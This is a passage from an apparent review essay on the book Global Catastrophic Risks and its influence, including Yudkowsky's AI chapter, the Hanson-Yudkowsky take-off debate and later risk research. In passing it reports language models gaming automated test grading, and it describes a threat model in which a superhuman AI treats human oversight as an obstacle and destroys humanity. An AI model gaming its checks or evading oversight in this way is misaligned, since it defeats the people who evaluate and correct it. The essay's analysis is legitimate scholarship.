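With k at 0.9994, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, before the process dies out. With k at 1.0006, the total grows without limit, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the first process has produced about 1,660 improvements and the second about 670,000. Steady effort can therefore have a sudden effect when it pushes k past 1.

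How suddenly a chain reaction grows depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's reactor, a round of fission took about a tenth of a second on average, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. Most neutrons came out almost instantly, but a small fraction came out seconds later, and only that delay made the reaction slow enough to control. AI research may have slow steps too, such as long training runs and experiments.

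The analogy also assumes that k stays constant. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose k starts at 1.0006 and falls by one millionth each round. It drops below 1 after about 600 rounds, when a round is only 20% larger than the first, and the process then fades. But k could also rise if a smarter AI found improvements more easily. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, which amounts to asking how k changes as the AI improves.

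If a sudden jump in intelligence is possible, the first AI to make one might decide everyone's future, so Yudkowsky wants it to be Friendly on the first try. He imagines it learning to design proteins, ordering them from laboratories and building molecular machinery within about a week. *Book review* (2008), on the Bayesian Investor blog, found his claims about speed implausible. It added that his argument requires only that being first gives a large advantage, which depends much less on how fast AI improves.

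### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, who wrote the book's chapter on social collapse, doubted that being first would matter so much. In *Two draft papers*, Hanson (2006) noted that Yudkowsky warned readers against trusting their intuitions about AI but seemed to rely on unstated intuitions of his own about rapid improvement. Hanson's main objection was that people innovate much faster together than alone, even though sharing ideas is far easier within one head than between two. An isolated AI would therefore need an enormous advantage in working alone to outgrow everyone else. Otherwise it would trade and exchange ideas with the rest of the world and become part of a growing economy.

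Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden take-off. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that planned to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it could take over most industries. He asked why anyone should believe a similar story about AI. The closest real case was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and deliberately used its tools to build better ones. Engelbart lost most of his funding a few years later. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

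Yudkowsky answered that nothing in history had improved itself in the way an AI could. Evolution produced increasingly complex animals, but natural selection itself hardly changed. Scientists made discoveries faster and faster with the same kind of brain. An AI that could rewrite all its own code would have no such fixed part, so he expected self-improvement to be either very slight or, above some threshold, explosive. He doubted that returns would diminish steeply, because evolution had produced human intelligence under roughly constant selection pressure without taking exponentially more time for each gain.

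Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, while economists had studied growth for decades. He also thought it fitted history badly. For example, writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and it did little for farmers. Hanson also expected rapid change. He inferred from past accelerations that the next one might cut the economy's doubling time to about a month. But he expected many people to share in it, because knowledge had leaked between competitors much more easily in the farming and industrial transitions than in earlier ones.

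A commenter objected that chip design was already recursive, since engineers use computers to design faster computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky suggested asking how much the progress of Intel's engineers would change if they had only computers from 1998, or sealed ones from 2018. He admitted that he didn't know the answer, but the question is a good way to think about k. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, he wrote that even a take-off lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument. That makes his position easier to defend, though two years would also give competitors time to copy the leader. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson still preferred to rely on established ideas about growth until someone saw an AI substantially improve itself.

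### The chapter and today's AI

Yudkowsky compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. Some researchers had believed that a layered network would be intelligent if they trained it with backpropagation, a method of adjusting its connections to reduce errors. The comparison was badly wrong about which methods would work, since today's leading AI systems are layered networks trained in this way.

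But he complained that those researchers could not explain why their method should produce intelligence, and success has not solved that problem. In the draft, he describes a path to disaster in which people accumulate working algorithms with no deep understanding of how the whole system works, yet believe it will be friendly. He also warns that the most powerful techniques might turn out to be opaque and unsuited to building Friendly AI. This describes developers' current position fairly well.

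Yudkowsky was half right about hardware. He called it "extremely questionable" to see large computers as the key to AI, but much of the progress since then has come from training larger networks with far more computing power. His more useful prediction was that better hardware reduces how much researchers need to understand and makes AI easier to build, but doesn't make Friendly AI any easier to build.

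Yudkowsky's hopes for mathematical proof have partly come true. In 2006, engineers already guided software through proofs that computer chips were correct, and he hoped an AI could check changes to its own code just as rigorously. Language models can now write proofs, including proofs about software, that a computer checks step by step.

Methods for verifying software are still a long way from verifying an AI's goals. A proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. "This program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to this size" can be stated exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of "beneficial". A model's behaviour also depends on billions of learned numbers, so a proof that its code runs correctly would not show how the model would behave. Even a proof that an AI would keep its goal through every redesign would not show that the goal was good.

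Technical failure of the kind Yudkowsky described has since occurred. Developers train language models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, and some models have learned to game the grading, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This is a milder version of the smiling-faces problem, in which training rewards the appearance of success. It also bears on Hibbard's reply, because some current models game the grading even though they are very good at recognising what people mean.

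Recursive self-improvement has become an ordinary subject at AI companies. Willison (2026) observed in *Research acceleration* that a September post by OpenAI used the abbreviation "RSI" without explaining it. The post described how coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, were changing its researchers' daily work. At the same time, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

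AI therefore already helps to improve AI, but that does not show whether k is above 1. Coding agents could speed up research a lot even if each improvement led to less than one further improvement. So far Hanson's picture fits better, because several companies have advanced together and none has pulled far ahead. AI has also become useful to researchers gradually, which fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view that self-improvement would be either negligible or explosive. But people still direct the research, so there could still be a threshold ahead.

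### Yudkowsky's change of strategy

In 2006 Yudkowsky thought a small, well-prepared group might solve the problem before anyone else built advanced AI. He ended the draft by hoping for "the exact application of an exact art". He thought stopping a technology altogether usually required an impossible degree of unanimity. He would not argue for limits on supercomputers, but he would not put much effort into fighting them either. He reasoned that computers were everywhere, so AI had no equivalent of the large, visible plants that enrich uranium.

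Yudkowsky has since reversed much of this strategy. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They call for an international halt, with controls on specialised AI chips. Such controls are more practical than they seemed in 2006, because the most advanced models now depend on huge data centres that are hard to hide. Yudkowsky now also favours using the time gained by a halt to make humans more intelligent. In the chapter, he warned against waiting for smarter humans to solve the problem, because he feared the biology would take too long.

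## Did the book help to create a field of research?

Early reviewers liked the book. In *Global Catastrophic Risks edited by Nick Bostrom & Milan Ćirković* (2009), a review for the journal *Risk Analysis*, Seth Baum of Pennsylvania State University wrote that the study of global catastrophic risks was "emerging as its own field". Until then, separate groups of researchers had mostly studied one danger each. Baum thought that putting the dangers side by side brought out what they had in common. For example, several come from technologies that also do a lot of good, so regulators face a similar dilemma with each. He thought the comparison also brought out disagreements, such as whether physicists should go ahead with supposedly dangerous experiments.

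Baum was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, since few institutions supported research on either. He thought the most glaring omission among the dangers was biodiversity loss. He also noted the absence of formal methods for collecting expert judgement, such as expert elicitation. He complained that several chapters had missing references and that some chapters were clearly more authoritative than others. He wanted a sequel about how to respond to the risks.

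The Future of Humanity Institute's page for the book quotes *Nature* as calling it "a mine of peer-reviewed information", but a promotional quote is weak evidence of the reviewer's overall opinion. A review on the Bayesian Investor blog considered the AI chapter probably the most important. It also drew the kind of conclusion the editors were hoping for when it suggested farming the sea to guard against crop failures after either a huge eruption or an asteroid impact, because mid-ocean temperatures are more stable than those on land.

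### The Oxford conference and its survey

The institute launched the book on the first evening of its Oxford conference, which ran from 17 to 20 July 2008. The programme listed 17 of the book's 25 authors, and its themes matched the book's four parts.

Some of the other talks led to later research. Jonathan Wiener, for example, spoke on "the tragedy of the uncommons" and developed the idea in a 2016 paper. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that people neglect disasters they have never experienced, that enormous death tolls move them less than a single death described in detail, and that ordinary legal penalties do not deter anyone from causing a catastrophe.

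Rafaela Hillerbrand, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord presented work on very small probabilities and published it in 2010. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) used their main point. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake. The chance of a mistake is then a million times larger than the calculated risk, so most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the physicists are wrong.

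The organisers also asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these median answers:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
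| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from any cause was 19%. AI is the only danger in the table with the same median for a billion deaths as for extinction. This suggests that many participants thought an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, whereas they expected even a terrible natural pandemic to leave survivors.

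Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They plotted the individual answers but did not state how many people took part. They also left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people meant zero. They expected several cognitive biases to have affected the guesses, including the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. Climate change was not on the list, but several participants added climate or ecological disasters.

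People who choose to attend a conference on catastrophes are probably also more worried than most experts. Bostrom later called the survey an "informal poll" and warned that the participants might not represent expert opinion. He still cited it when he wrote that estimates of 10–20% for existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. The survey is reasonable evidence of what this group believed in 2008, but very weak evidence of the actual risk.

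### A shared term with several meanings

The book's clearest contribution to later research was the term "global catastrophic risk". Jehn and colleagues date the term to 2008 and credit the book with making it prominent. They searched a large database for documents that mention global catastrophic risk or existential risk and found 3,437. Judging by citations and the database's relevance score, they put the book among the three most prominent works in the field, with Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of the three.

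However, the older term, "existential risk", is still more popular. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, found 455 documents on existential risk in the Scopus database up to 2024 and only 131 on global catastrophic risk. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because people also write about "existential risks" to an industry or a company.

Sundaram and Mani call the book's definition the most widely used in the field, though they find its figures of 10 million deaths and 10 trillion dollars in damage fairly arbitrary. ÓhÉigeartaigh still cites those figures in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). But other researchers have set much higher thresholds. A 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation used the death of at least 10% of the world's population. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed at least 25%, along with severe disruption of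 essential systems such as the food supply.

With 8 billion people alive, these thresholds come to 800 million and 2 billion deaths, or 80 and 200 times the book's figure. COVID-19 caused about 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps as many as 20 million in all, so it may count as a global catastrophe by the book's definition, but it falls far short of the other two thresholds. Even the Spanish flu, one of the editors' examples, killed at most about 5.4% of the world's population. Kemp and colleagues chose the higher figure to separate unprecedented disasters from those humanity has already experienced.

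The term also entered American law in 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires national disaster planning to take such risks into account. As Sundaram and Mani quote it, the Act covers risks that could destroy critical infrastructure or cause "significant harm to human civilization", with no minimum number of deaths. Its examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. The book has chapters on all of these, but most were already familiar from earlier works such as Rees's. The Act is therefore evidence that the term spread, but not that the book persuaded legislators.

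### People, centres and money

Several people connected with the book kept working on the subject. Ćirković became one of its most prolific authors. In 2018, Rees and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk proposed a new classification of catastrophic risks, and he wrote the preface to another collection on the subject, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023). Baum founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011. According to Jehn and colleagues, he and David Denkenberger, who works mainly on food supplies after a catastrophe, have published more documents in the field than anyone else.

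Baum probably provides the best evidence that the book influenced institutions. He praised it in a review, asked for more work of the same kind and soon founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. But he was already interested in the subject when he reviewed the book, so he might have done much the same without it.

The case is weaker for the other centres. The Future of Humanity Institute was founded in 2005, before the book came out. Accounts date the Cambridge centre to 2011 or 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, which also works on existential risk, was founded in 2014. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field, attributes much of this growth to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters provided money and recruits for both old and new centres.

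The timing fits their explanation better than the idea that the book set off a boom. Jehn and colleagues count only about 10 documents in 2010, two years after publication, but more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the risks only in passing, but a separate collection that researchers checked by hand has grown similarly.

### AI risk as an academic subject

Academic work had already described the dangers of AI before Yudkowsky's chapter. Bostrom's 2002 paper included a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Beard and Torres describe this as an echo of Yudkowsky's ideas. His chapter contributed by putting those ideas in an Oxford University Press book, alongside discussions of asteroids and influenza, where academics could easily cite them.

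By the mid-2010s, academics who wrote about advanced AI were citing the chapter alongside *Superintelligence*. They were largely separate from the researchers in "machine ethics", who mostly studied how existing systems should make moral decisions. The chapter therefore helped to define AI risk as an academic subject, but *Superintelligence* probably did more to popularize it.

AI has since become the largest topic in the literature on global catastrophic and existential risk, with climate change close behind. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the most discussed way AI could cause human extinction is that we lose control of a system with superhuman abilities. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and wipe us out because it was indifferent to our survival. This is very close to Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could destroy humanity without any human-like wish to harm people. ÓhÉigeartaigh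 adds that the subject is still controversial and that many leading researchers consider such an outcome highly unlikely.

### The field after the institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ćirković had finished the book, closed in 2024. The Cambridge centre, Baum's institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters remained among the field's main research organisations.

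The field was still small in 2025. Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of its publications, that about three-quarters of its authors were men, and that no journal covered its full range. Sundaram and Mani knew of no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focused on these risks. Their review was for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, which suggests that interest had spread well beyond the universities where the subject began.

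### An earlier starting date

Beard and Torres date the start of the field to Bostrom's 2002 paper rather than the 2008 book. Earlier writers had mostly warned about particular dangers, while Bostrom considered them together and asked how they could affect humanity's whole future.

They describe what followed as three "waves" of research:

- **Transhumanism** shaped the work of the early 2000s. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Bostrom combined this with a form of utilitarianism on which it is better for more happy people to exist, so losing a vast future would be an enormous loss.
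- **Effective altruism** became the main influence after 2009. Its supporters compared problems by importance, neglect and how easily people could make progress on them. Many decided to concentrate on the long-term future, and especially on AI.
- **The study of complex systems** drew in researchers from fields such as disaster studies and environmental science during the 2010s. They paid more attention to how failures spread through society and disagreed more openly about ethics.

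Beard and Torres do not claim that each wave replaced the one before, and many researchers belonged to more than one. Their choice of 2002 is convincing as the date when the central idea appeared. But one philosopher's paper does not establish a field, and the 2008 book is better evidence that specialists in many subjects were willing to treat the dangers they studied as related.

The link to transhumanism also fits the 2002 paper better than the book. In that paper, Bostrom classed humanity surviving but never becoming "posthuman" as an existential disaster. Beard and Torres reasonably point out that most people do not share this goal and may dismiss research that depends on it. Transhumanist concerns do appear in the book, such as when the editors treat ageing as an ongoing catastrophe. But Kilbourne's case for pandemic preparation and Cirincione's for nuclear disarmament make sense to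 someone who only wants to protect people alive today.

The broader term "global catastrophic risk" may therefore have made it easier for people with other values to join the field. Beard and Torres report that some later researchers prefer it. One reason comes from the philosopher Karin Kuhlemann, who thinks extinction would be bad mainly because the people who went through it would suffer. On that view, a disaster that kills billions is not so different from one that kills everyone.

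### Sorting by cause

Beard and Torres also object to the way the book divides dangers into natural events, unintended consequences and hostile acts. The method is to find what could start a disaster and then look for ways to stop it. They think this works only when a disaster has a few simple causes. It can also lead researchers to neglect slow, untidy problems. Kuhlemann's examples of such problems include soil erosion, overfishing and the loss of biodiversity, which Baum had noted was missing from the book.

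The main alternative comes from disaster studies. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, write it as

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in society, and exposure connects the two. If any of the three is zero, so is the risk. The formula is more useful for organising research than for calculating risk, because there are no agreed units for vulnerability or exposure.

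A volcanic super-eruption shows the difference. Someone who sorts dangers by cause would classify it as natural and ask how often it happens. Rampino estimates an average of at least one every 50,000 years, or about 0.2% a century, and nobody knows how to prevent one. In the formula, the eruption is the hazard, the worldwide loss of sunlight is the exposure, and the food supply's dependence on sunlight is the vulnerability. Governments could reduce the risk by storing food or developing other ways to produce it, even if an eruption remained just as likely.

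This approach also changes which volcanoes matter. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 search for volcanoes near clusters of shipping lanes, submarine cables and other essential systems. An eruption much smaller than those Rampino's chapter covers might still do worldwide damage if it struck one of these places.

A technology can also affect several dangers at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the hidden weapons that nuclear powers rely on to deter an attack. The book covers pandemics, totalitarianism and nuclear war in separate chapters, so it has no obvious place for this problem. Liu and colleagues also worry that a simple technical fix for one danger could give governments a false sense of security about the rest.

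Some of this criticism is unfair to the book. Bostrom and Ćirković stressed from the start that different disasters share pathways, and they said they divided the hazards merely for convenience. Hanson's whole chapter is about vulnerability, as is Rampino's concern with famine. Some participants at the conference also recommended preparing for categories of disaster instead of individual types.

But the critics are right about how the book turned out. It lists social collapse as one of the hazards under unintended consequences, although collapse could follow from almost any hazard in the other chapters. Most contributors stay within their own specialities, and nobody systematically examines how all the hazards would affect a weak point such as the food supply. Jehn and colleagues found that research on food security after a catastrophe became a distinct part of the field only from 2015, and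 that it grew directly out of the field's founding texts.

Researchers still sort risks by cause, partly because someone has to find out how often volcanoes erupt or how a virus spreads. Baum called the book's categories fuzzy but helpful. ÓhÉigeartaigh also goes through the dangers one at a time in his 2025 review, from asteroids to AI, though he thinks that if a pandemic contributed to human extinction, it would most likely do so in combination with other disasters.
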